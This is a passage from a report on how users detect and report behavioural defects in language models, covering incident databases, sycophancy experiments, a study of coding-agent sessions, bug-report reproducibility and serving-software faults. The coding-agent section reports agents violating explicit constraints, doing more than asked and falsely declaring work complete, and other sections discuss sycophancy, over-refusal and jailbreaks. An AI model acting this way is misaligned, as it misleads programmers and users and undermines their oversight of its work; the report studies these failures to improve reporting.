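Visibility also affects records much broader than a single tracker. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who build products on models that others have trained, and drew up a list of eight safety concerns. They asked 86 more developers to rate the importance of each concern from 1 to 5. They then sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, under the same eight headings, allowing a case to go under more than one.

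The three concerns that developers rated lowest had the most incidents:

- Irresponsible or unintended use scored 4.21 and had 270 incidents.
- Harmful, biased or inappropriate output scored 4.24 and had 283.
- Poor reliability scored 4.27 and had 440.

By contrast, risks in the original training data scored 4.52 and had only four incidents. The highest and lowest scores are only 0.35 points apart, so this mismatch may not mean that developers worry about the wrong things. As Gao and colleagues point out, the database also records failures from the user's side, so it contains few that concern data. When bad training data causes harm, the public sees a bad answer and may never learn the cause. Four incidents are therefore weak evidence that training data rarely does harm.

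These developers could pass their users' complaints on to the model's makers, but many don't collect them systematically. Asking users for safety feedback was the least frequent safety practice in the survey. It averaged 2.86 on a four-point scale, and 12.8% of respondents never did it.

### Refusing too much and complying too readily

Safety training can leave a model refusing harmless requests or helping with harmful ones, and users have a reason to report only the refusals. A user who is wrongly refused goes without an answer, knows the request was harmless and wants the developer to change the model, while a user who gets help with a harmful request has what they wanted. The person harmed, such as the target of a scam, usually never sees the conversation and may not know that a model was involved.

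Harmful compliance does show up in other records. Gao and colleagues classed 27.7% of the 874 incidents as malicious use, a problem that participants in the chatbot survey rarely thought of. A developer who adjusted a model's refusals only in response to tracker complaints would keep loosening them, because almost all the complaints are about excessive refusal. This could make the model worse even if every complaint is justified.

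Sycophancy is a milder form of excessive compliance, and experiments show that people often like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also expressed more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity. The result held whether they read about hypothetical situations or talked to the model themselves.

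In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions and tested how well each version held on to correct answers when a simulated user pushed for wrong ones. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version, and another 198 each get feedback on emails from one. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% under pressure, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the most sycophantic version no worse than the one without special instructions.

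However, the participants had little chance to catch the sycophantic version in an error, because they discussed questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and each person talked to only one version. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer to hear falsehoods. It does suggest that users who encounter a sycophantic model in ordinary conversation will have no complaint to file, so the defect won't appear on a tracker.

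Feedback from satisfied users can help cause sycophancy. Frik and colleagues recount OpenAI's explanation that one factor behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update was an additional training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A tracker is not directly connected to training, but it also depends on users to object to answers that please them.

Records of programmers at work show that users often object when a model acting on their files does more than they asked.

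### Misalignment in coding sessions

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Its logs contain complaints that never reach a tracker, because a dissatisfied programmer can type "no, I said…" and carry on. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The logs came from programmers who had published them alongside their code or had opted in to public logging.

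The study counts an episode as misalignment only if the programmer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. A language model first extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded those that the log didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two human experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The episodes fall into seven forms, and one episode can have more than one:

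| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violating an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Expands a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the programmer wants | 27.0% | Builds endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | Declares all ten tasks complete just before the feature fails |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | Adds a test that expects the wrong year |
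| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | Blames old settings for errors in the current code |
| Doing more than asked | 10.2% | Changes a slide's format when asked only why it looks that way |
| Running malformed commands | 2.9% | Uses syntax that the command line doesn't accept |

Tang and colleagues use "misalignment" more broadly than this report uses "alignment defect". Their term includes faulty code and malformed commands, which are usually failures of skill. Violated constraints come closest to alignment defects, since the model acts against an instruction. Inaccurate self-reports are harder to classify, because an agent that announces success without checking may be careless rather than deceptive. Either way, the programmer is misled and typically finds out only when something breaks.

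Misalignment per programmer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking one. Because the overall rate fell, the growing share of inaccurate self-reports doesn't mean that agents misreport their work more often than before. That trend is also weaker than the one for violated constraints. It is statistically significant for all sessions together, but not for agents inside code editors and agents on the command line analyzed separately. Inaccurate self-reports are a bigger problem on the command line, and command-line sessions became more common over the period, so some of the growth may come from the changing mix. The share of violated constraints grew significantly in both settings.

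In terms of the reporting formula, these programmers had met a defect, noticed it and blamed the agent, but the study did not measure how many went on to report it to anyone. A comparison with issue trackers suggests that many such complaints are never reported. Ignored instructions made up only 2.1% of the failures that Yu and colleagues confirmed on GitHub, while violated constraints made up 38.3% of the episodes in this study. The two figures have different denominators, since a crash that stops a program from loading would never appear in a conversation with an agent. But the difference in what people experience would have to be very large to explain the whole gap without a difference in what they report.

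Only one of the two collections records which model produced each response, and 94.9% of its responses come from Claude models, which are not open-weight. The study therefore shows what users of coding agents notice, but provides little evidence of how often any open-weight model misbehaves.

The method probably misses many defects even when programmers noticed them. Someone who silently corrects a line of code leaves no complaint in the log, and the method can't detect a false report that nobody caught. Agents rarely expose their own mistakes. In the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting only 3% of the time. Such logs will contain fewer complaints as people hand over more work without checking it.

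### Whether users find what experts miss

Research on older algorithms gives a more hopeful view of ordinary users. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) argue that users find harms that professional testers miss, because they use a system in situations the testers didn't foresee and have cultural knowledge the testers lack. One company spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) makes the same argument but cites Shen and colleagues for it, so it isn't independent support.

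In September 2020, a PhD student posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only the student. Other users uploaded pictures of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell in various arrangements, and the previews kept showing McConnell. Someone swapped the colours of the two men's ties to rule out tie colour as the explanation. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it, and in May 2021 it removed the automatic cropping.

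Users were less successful in other cases. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets about four systems, including Twitter's cropping. One was Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as paintings and often made non-white people look white. The app's description later included an apology and a promise to fix the problem, but the problem remained when the study was published. Another was the Apple Card. A programmer reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's although they filed joint tax returns, and many other customers described similar experiences. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination. The users had found real differences between customers but had not identified the cause.

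These cases support the claim that users can find harms that experts miss, but they can't show how often users do so. The cases are all well-known controversies, so they exclude any harm that no user noticed.

The argument about cultural knowledge applies best to open-weight models, which people use in many more languages than a developer's staff can read. An outside tester might not have thought to raise the Chinese complaint about DeepSeek-V3 and traditional knowledge. Whether or not DeepSeek agrees with the complaint, the company has learned something about how some users see the model.

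The way users put pressure on companies through Twitter carries over less well to issue trackers. Most participants in the four Twitter cases posted only once, and Li, Kingsley and colleagues found that passing on others' posts and expressing anger seemed especially important in getting a response. A thousand angry posts on Twitter can attract journalists and regulators, but on a Hugging Face tab a maintainer can hide them as clutter, and illucent's angry report attracted only mockery. Twitter could also change its cropping for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't change every copy already downloaded.

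The largest difference is in how easily users can detect the defects. Users can see a bad crop at a glance and compare credit limits with each other, but those who compare notes on a flattering model may find only that they both like it. Cha also argues that when an assistant adapts to each user, harm can build up over a long history that nobody else can see, and two people from the same group may disagree about whether the same answer is harmful. This is an argument from a position paper, not an experimental finding. It applies less to bare weights, which retain nothing between conversations, than to products that add memory.

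Training may help people notice more. In *WeAudit* (2025), researchers gave users a tool for finding bias in AI-generated images. Four months later, 15 of the 17 who answered a follow-up survey said the session had changed their awareness of how such systems could cause harm, and about half had since looked for bias in their daily use of AI. Those who answered were likely the more interested participants, and the tool dealt with images, where users can see bias for themselves once they know what to look for.

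## What makes a behavioural report reproducible

A user who files a report about a model's behaviour has to convince a maintainer who has never seen the fault. Maintainers usually start by trying to reproduce it, because otherwise they can't study it or check that a change has fixed it. Software researchers have long studied what helps maintainers reproduce faults, and much of their advice applies to language models. But a model, unlike most software, can fail at random, and often nobody has written down what it should have done instead.

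### What maintainers of ordinary software need

Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla for *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008). They received 466 responses and kept the consistent ones, from 130 developers and 215 reporters. Developers marked every kind of information they had used to fix bugs, then the three kinds that had helped most. Reporters marked what they had provided, then the three hardest things to provide. Each percentage below is the share of people who put an item in their top three, among those who had used or provided it.

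| Item | Most helpful to developers | Hardest for reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the function calls in progress when the program failed) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case (a small input or program that triggers the fault) | 51% | 75% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 2% |
| Screenshot | 26% | 8% |
| Expected behaviour | 22% | 3% |
| Version | 12% | 1% |

The information reporters usually provided was almost unrelated to what developers found most helpful (a rank correlation of −0.035, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet when asked what developers need, reporters ranked the information in nearly the same order as developers did (0.839). They knew what to provide but found it hard to produce. Everyone in the reporter group had filed at least 25 reports, so first-time reporters may not know what to provide.

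Many projects now request this information through a template, a form that appears when someone opens an issue. *To Follow or Not to Follow* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found that among popular GitHub projects with issue templates, 85% ask about the software environment, 82% for steps to reproduce and 73% for expected or actual behaviour.

Studies disagree about whether templates speed up repairs. *An empirical analysis of issue templates usage in large-scale projects on github* reports an average resolution time of 103 days with templates and 381 without. Li, Yu and colleagues followed projects for a year before and after they adopted templates. New issues and comments declined, but the time to close an issue started to rise. They suggest that templates deter invalid reports, which maintainers used to close quickly, so the remaining issues take longer on average. The before-and-after comparison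 is better evidence of what a template does, because projects with and without templates may differ in other ways. Li, Yu and colleagues also suspect that some people give up when faced with the form. Losing even a few reports this way would matter on a model page that gets only a handful of alignment complaints.

Maintainers can also ask reporters for missing details. *BRQGen* (Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues, 2026) studied incomplete reports about Home Assistant, a home-automation program, and the Brave browser. Home Assistant reporters who answered took a median of about half an hour when maintainers asked within an hour, and nearly ten hours when maintainers waited more than four. The difference may partly reflect whether reporters were still at their computers. For reports about a model, a late question may be useless because the user may have updated the software or lost the conversation.

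AI agents now often make the first attempt at a repair, and they need different information than human developers do. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 441 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. Of these, 85% gave steps to reproduce the bug and 48% described the environment. The odds of a successful repair were three to four times as high when the report suggested a fix. In 65 especially complete reports, removing the steps and the expected behaviour made no significant difference. A suggested fix can therefore partly make up for missing steps when the fault is in code. Users can't suggest a fix to a model's weights, so their reports depend more on steps to reproduce the behaviour.

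A complete report may still not describe a bug. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, reclassified 7,401 issues that developers of five Java projects had marked as fixed, based on the kind of work that resolved them. Of the issues filed as bugs, 33.8% had led to something else, such as a new feature, an improvement or a documentation change.

### The same items for a model

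Most of these items have a counterpart in a report about a model's behaviour, though some become much longer.

| In a bug report | In a report about a model |
|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | The whole conversation and system prompt, the sampling settings and the limit on answer length |
| Observed behaviour | Every output, the number of runs and the number that failed |
| Expected behaviour | The passage in the developer's documentation that the output contradicts |
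| Version and environment | The revision of the weights, the chat template, any quantization, the numerical precision, the inference software and its version, and the hardware |
| Test case | A script that sends the prompts, and a rule for deciding which answers are failures |
| Stack trace | None |

Behavioural reports have no stack trace, which is a serious loss because a stack trace often leads a programmer close to the faulty line. A model's written reasoning may offer a clue about the cause, but it isn't a record of the computation that produced the answer.

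Users may leave out the settings because they seem to have little effect on a model's behaviour. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of the answer. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% right with a limit of 1,024. Even a limit of 256, which looks reasonable for such problems, cut off 59.2% of the answers. In a separate run with reasoning switched on, the model spent an average of 256 tokens on reasoning and none on an answer. A user who saw only the blank reply might well report it as a refusal.

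Inference software can also affect whether a fault is reproducible. Verma cites a 2026 survey that ran identical weights in different programs. The success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 percentage points. A maintainer who uses a different program from the reporter may fail to reproduce an accurately reported fault. Trying the prompts with a second inference provider can help to show whether the fault comes from the weights or the software.

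The report also needs to include the scoring rule. Verma applied three automatic rules for picking out the final number to the same set of answers to the mathematics problems, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The rules disagreed this much even though each problem has one right answer, so rules for judging flattery or bias will probably disagree more. If the reporter attaches every output, a maintainer who dislikes the rule can apply another.

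### How many tries a random failure takes

Suppose a fault occurs with probability *p* each time someone runs a prompt, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs 2% of the time, a maintainer who tries the prompt 20 times misses it with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So a conscientious maintainer has a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close a valid report as impossible to reproduce. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the maintainer needs enough runs to bring the probability of missing it down to 5%:

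*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, or 149 runs

| Failure rate | Chance of missing it in 20 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The last column is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate. The formula also shows that a clean result proves little, since 20 failure-free runs rule out only failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence.

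Measuring how often a fault occurs takes more runs than seeing it once. Three failures in 149 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. Testing a repair also takes many runs. If the true rate is 2%, a maintainer who changes nothing and runs the prompt another 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the fault is gone. A reporter who writes "3 failures in 149 runs" instead of "sometimes" lets the maintainer work out how many runs the test needs.

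Doing 149 runs takes little computing time when the answers are short, but more than six days when each run is an hour of work by a coding agent.

### Why a fixed seed helps only in part

A reporter can try to avoid these calculations by removing the randomness, but in practice the answers can still differ between runs. One method is to set the temperature to zero, which makes the model take the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). Another is to keep random sampling but fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that the generator repeats the same draws.

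The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of its additions can depend on the size of the batch. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, which then affects everything it writes afterwards.

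*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes the lab's test on a large Qwen3 model, in which a thousand identical requests produced 80 different answers. All 80 agreed for the first 102 tokens, so a short refusal might be easier to reproduce than a fault that appears late in a long answer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the accuracy of four models using greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one small DeepSeek reasoning model on a 30-question mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, or between two and three questions. A Qwen model that doesn't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower and needs more memory, the variation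 on this test disappeared for both models.

A seed alone can't make a model's output reproducible because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls the random draws but not the rounding. Some inference software can now control both. SGLang has a mode that keeps rounding consistent by adding numbers in the same order for any batch size, and users can set a seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in this mode. People who run their own copy of a model can switch it on, but an inference provider's customers depend on the provider to enable it. Thinking Machines Lab cautions that results may still change with the graphics card or software version.

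A seed that reproduces a bad answer every time shows that the model can give that answer, but not how often it does. Greedy decoding may never show a fault that appears in 2% of sampled answers. If the set-up is fully deterministic, 149 greedy runs all produce the same output, so the table above doesn't apply. Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs, reported with an average and a margin of error, when resources allow. A behavioural report should give the failure rate from such runs and, if possible, a seed that reproduces one failure for the maintainer to examine.

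### What one screenshot can show

Many users report a bad answer by posting a screenshot, which could show either a rare accident or a systematic fault. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model the same question once, and anyone who gets a bad answer posts a screenshot of it. If the model fails one time in a thousand, the chance of at least one screenshot is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it fails half the time, a screenshot is practically certain. The systematic fault makes a screenshot only about 1.6 times as likely, so seeing one hardly helps the maintainer tell which kind of fault the model has.

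A bad answer is much stronger evidence of the systematic fault if the maintainer chose the question in advance and asked it only once. That result is 500 times as likely with the systematic fault as with the rare one. The screenshot is weaker evidence, even if it shows the same answer word for word, because nobody posted the good answers.

If a fault occurs in 2% of runs, a single user who runs the prompt 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and may post only that output. Reporters can avoid this selective reporting by choosing the prompts and the number of runs before looking at any results, then publishing all the outputs.

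A report should also give results for each prompt separately. A 2% failure rate over 50 prompts could mean that every prompt fails occasionally or that one prompt always fails. In the second case, a maintainer with the exact wording can reproduce the fault on the first attempt.

### Stating what the model should have done

Herzig and colleagues suspect that so many reports were misfiled because users tend to treat every problem as a bug, while developers think about what work it requires. Developers also disagree among themselves. Some cases are easy. Under the study's rules, for example, one common type of Java crash automatically counted as a bug. It is hard to write an equally simple rule for sycophancy, because a model *should* change its answer when a user points out a real mistake, and people disagree about how much encouragement is too much.

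A model card can settle some disputes by stating what the developer intends and what the model can't do. A number is more useful because users can test it. If Meta's reported false-refusal rate of 0.05% for Llama 2 held for a user's 1,000 harmless prompts, five or more refusals would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 such tests. The rate depends on the choice of prompts, so a published figure is most useful when the developer also publishes the test set.

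Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how their models should act and which instructions take priority. If a reporter quotes a specific passage, the maintainer can check whether the output contradicts it, which is easier than judging whether the output is bad. This works poorly if the passage only tells the model to be honest and helpful, or if the developer wrote the specification for its own chat service and doesn't apply it to the open weights. A specification can also show that the developer intends the behaviour, in which case more evidence that it occurs won't settle the complaint.

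Without any such document, a reporter can still look for inconsistency. If a model praises an essay when the user claims to have written it but criticises the same essay when the user attributes it to someone else, even a reporter who doesn't know how good the essay is can tell that at least one assessment is unreliable.

Sometimes the right response is to change the documentation, as developers did for 5.1% of the supposed bugs that Herzig and colleagues examined. A developer who can't soon retrain a model can at least add the fault to the model card.

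### A sycophancy complaint, rewritten

A user might post this complaint with a screenshot of the model's apology: "This model is a total yes-man. I told it the answer was wrong and it just caved. Please fix." A maintainer can't tell from this which weights or settings the user had, how often the problem happens, or whether the first answer was in fact wrong, in which case the model was right to change it.

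The table shows how the same user could turn the complaint into a test. All its details are invented too.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model abandons correct answers when a user objects without giving a reason |
| Expectation | The model card: "The model should not change a correct answer merely because a user disagrees" |
| Model | Official weights, with the revision identifier; BF16; no quantization; official chat template |
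| Software | Name and version of the inference program; type and number of graphics cards |
| Settings | No system prompt; temperature 0.7; top-p 0.95; up to 1,024 tokens per answer |
| Prompts | 50 factual questions, each with one short, undisputed answer |
| Test | After the first answer, the user writes "I don't think that's right"; 10 runs per question |
| Comparison | The user writes "Please repeat your final answer" instead; 10 runs per question |
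| Scoring | Count only conversations with a correct first answer; a wrong final answer is a failure |
| Result | 126 failures in 420 conversations after an objection (30%); 8 in 416 in the comparison (2%) |
| Quick demonstration | Question 17, which failed in 9 of 10 runs |
| Attachments | The script, the answer key and all 1,000 conversations |

The comparison is essential because a model that gave a wrong final answer 30% of the time in both conditions would be unreliable but not sycophantic. The 28-point gap is the evidence that the objection itself causes the additional wrong answers. The scoring rule excludes conversations in which the model began with a wrong answer and should have reconsidered.

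The 420 conversations repeat the same 50 questions, so they provide less information than 420 different questions would. The reporter should therefore base the margin of error on how much the results vary from question to question.

Question 17 lets a busy maintainer see the fault within a minute. If it really triggers the fault 90% of the time, two attempts will both miss it only 1% of the time. However, the reporter chose this question because it triggered the fault most often, so luck probably inflated its observed failure rate.

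The maintainer can run the same script on the next version of the model to check whether the fault has gone. Few users will do this much work, though, and even the experienced reporters in Bettenburg and colleagues' survey found test cases the hardest thing to provide. Developers could make it easier. Li, Yu and colleagues found that some GitHub projects give users a command that collects details of their software to paste into a report. Inference programs could also collect the conversation, template, settings and revision of the weights.

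Software could also ask the reporter for missing details. Sungur and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to read bug reports and write follow-up questions. Depending on the model, its questions covered between 35% and 52% of those that maintainers had asked. It might do worse on complaints about a chatbot's honesty, since the researchers built and tested it for ordinary bugs. But even a simple program could ask users how many times they had tried the prompt.

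## Telling a defect in the weights from a defect in the serving software

A maintainer who reproduces a bad answer still has to find its cause. The weights only turn a list of tokens into probabilities for the next one. Serving software prepares the list, picks a token and turns the result back into text, and whoever runs the model chooses that software and its settings. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that a hosted model is therefore a different service at each provider, and that each service can change over time. A maintainer can't locate the defect from a complaint that names only the model.

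### How sound weights give bad answers

The chat template formats the prompt before it reaches the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 can answer with or without written reasoning, and its template selects the mode. To turn reasoning on, DeepSeek's documented template ends the prompt with a tag that opens a thinking block, so the model starts its reply inside the block and writes only the closing tag. In the thread *Deepseek v3.1 terminus bugs*, a user of the inference provider SambaNova reported the missing opening tag as a fault. Staff promised to check, a second user wrote "Still unfixed", and staff apologised for the delay. The likely explanation is that the template supplies the opening tag, but nobody in the thread mentioned this.

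Chat programs use the think tag to separate the model's reasoning from its answer. In *Fixing the Missing think Tag Glitch When Running DeepSeek V3.2 GGUF*, a chat program displayed the reasoning as ordinary text because the inference software had not loaded the template. In *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*, the reasoning field came back empty although the model had reasoned. Users could easily blame the weights in both cases, since the model appears to ramble in the first and to skip its reasoning in the second.

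A template fault might look like a loss of safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on harmless answers weakened a model's refusals more when the examples used the chat template. The paper's proposed explanation is that refusals depend partly on the tokens that mark each speaker's turn. The experiment changed the weights, so it doesn't show what a faulty template does to an unchanged model.

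The tokenizer splits the finished prompt into tokens and gives each one a number. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which an updated tokenizer no longer matched vLLM, and the model failed to enter its reasoning mode properly. It would have seemed to users that the model had become worse at solving problems.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines refusals that come and go with the temperature and random seed, which affect how the software picks each token. Other settings, such as reasoning effort, can fail to reach the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort on Amazon's Bedrock service because the setting was not arriving correctly from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. A user who had asked for high effort could have mistaken this for a defect in the weights.

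Quantization can produce a fault that looks rare and random. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking providers, it may change the average output only moderately while making the worst runs much worse, so a user could have many normal conversations and then a very bad one. Providers don't always disclose the precision they use, as *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's chatbot comparison site, points out. Low precision can also come from the original developer. Moonshot AI itself released *Kimi K2.6* weights in a 4-bit format, according to the model card. An issue report should therefore include who quantized the model and to what precision.

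A mistake in the inference software, which does the model's arithmetic, can make the model seem stupid. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. vLLM was misapplying sliding-window attention, which restricts parts of the model to recent tokens. Asked to add up a food order, the model answered $29 on the reference software and $100 on the faulty version. The fault produced no error message, and developers spent months on wrong explanations.

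Such silent faults are common. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five inference programs and found that more than 35% of their bugs caused symptoms other than a crash, such as repeated or incoherent text.

### The causes that Yu and colleagues could record

The GitHub study sorted failures by cause as well as by symptom. The 239 reports of "incorrect functionality" divide as follows:

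| Cause | Reports | Share | Main component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 69 | 29% | Incompatible libraries and systems (67) |
| User's configuration | 70 | 29% | Wrong settings (63) |
| Data or quantization | 37 | 15% | Quantization and numerical problems (35) |
| Software defect | 63 | 26% | Tokenizer and text processing (41) |
| Unknown | 0 | 0% | |

These headings cover 27 specific causes. None of the causes the paper describes is behaviour the model learned in training. The closest is "core algorithm defect", which the paper introduces as bugs in the logic of the model itself. But the examples it gives are faults in code, such as the code that samples tokens or penalises repetition.

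The table therefore can't show how often the weights caused a failure, because the annotators didn't have that option. Training could well have caused some of the 15 reported cases of ignored instructions, but the annotators would still have had to attribute them to a library, a setting or a bug. Yu and colleagues conclude that users struggle mainly with deployment and not with "intrinsic model flaws". This may be true of the 705 failures as a whole, most of which were crashes, but the classification of causes is not evidence for it.

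The empty "unknown" row is also surprising, because the annotators assigned a cause to every wrong output but could not find the cause of 19 crashes, even though crashes usually leave a log. The last filter, which kept only definite failures, may have removed the bad answers that nobody could explain. The annotators may also have settled for the nearest technical cause.

In the study's defence, the annotators built their list of causes from the reports rather than fixing it in advance. If users had identified training as the cause in many threads, the list would probably have included it. But users could rarely do this. They can show that a setting was wrong by changing it, whereas showing that training caused an answer means ruling out everything else. The counts are therefore good evidence that faulty setups often cause garbled and repetitive text, but they provide almost no information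 about flattery or bias.

### Moonshot's tests of other providers

Moonshot has published the fullest account of a developer trying to separate defects in the weights from defects in the serving software. After it released Kimi K2, users gave it a lot of feedback about the precision of the model's tool calls. The company observed large differences between providers and published *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test anyone can run. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the test's purpose as helping people choose a provider on performance as well as cost and speed.

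The next model, K2 Thinking, drew frequent reports of odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces "a significant portion" of them to wrong sampling settings but gives no figure. Moonshot made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and began checking that users passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Another benchmark then showed a stark difference between Moonshot's service and a third party's, and tests of more providers showed that such differences were widespread.

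The tool-call test sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It has two measures:

- **Trigger F1** measures whether the model calls a tool on the same occasions. Precision is the share of the provider's calls that Moonshot's service also made, recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
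- **Schema accuracy** is the share of the provider's calls that have the required format.

For example, Kimi K2-0905 called a tool 1,325 times when running on vLLM and 1,274 times when running on Moonshot's service. The published precision and recall imply that 1,086 of these calls coincided. Precision was 82% (1,086 ÷ 1,325), recall was 85% (1,086 ÷ 1,274), and F1 was 84%.

Moonshot's service also disagrees with itself, because the model's output is random. Repeated runs for K2-0905 had an average F1 of 84%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. For K2 Thinking the average was only 76% and the threshold is 73%. These are some of the results for K2-0905, dated 15 November 2025:

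| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Baseline |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | Above threshold |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.7% | Above threshold |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | Above threshold |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

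A Nebius customer would have found that Kimi seldom used its tools, while a Together customer would have found that it often called them incorrectly. Either could have filed a reasonable complaint about the model on Moonshot's page. A provider's result for one model also doesn't reliably predict its result for another. On the same day, DeepInfra had 100% schema accuracy with K2-0905 and 86.9% with K2 Thinking.

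With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader verifier with six checks. The first confirms that the provider enforces the right settings. Others cover images, tool calls and coding, and one uses long mathematical answers to expose quantization faults that short tests miss. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to its models so that they can find faults before users do.

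Moonshot sells access to Kimi and has an interest in showing that rivals serve it badly, but independent tests also find large differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran official weights on its own hardware and compared providers' results with its own. On a set of tool-calling tasks, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% in this reference setup and 22% at some providers, but most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. In Epoch AI's tests of GLM-4.6 on difficult science questions, scores ranged from about 80% to below 40% across 15 providers, according to The Decoder. Overloaded servers explain part of that range, because Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer.

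Moonshot's verifier measures how closely a provider's results agree with those of Moonshot's official service. It is useful for clearing a provider of blame, but it can't find a defect that the official service shares. For example, if Kimi flatters users on the official service, a provider that reproduces the flattery perfectly will pass.

### Tracing failed tool calls in vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how someone found the causes behind one of these bad results. The writer ran K2-0905 on vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls from Moonshot's test, where the official service had managed more than 1,200. In most of the other cases the model had called no tool at all.

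The writer first built each prompt outside vLLM, using the model's own template code, and sent the finished text to a part of vLLM that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and inference arithmetic had not changed, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. The prompts lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model was continuing the user's text. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template function only the options it declares by name, and Kimi's function accepted the option that adds this marker without naming it. Moonshot added the name to a configuration file on Hugging Face.

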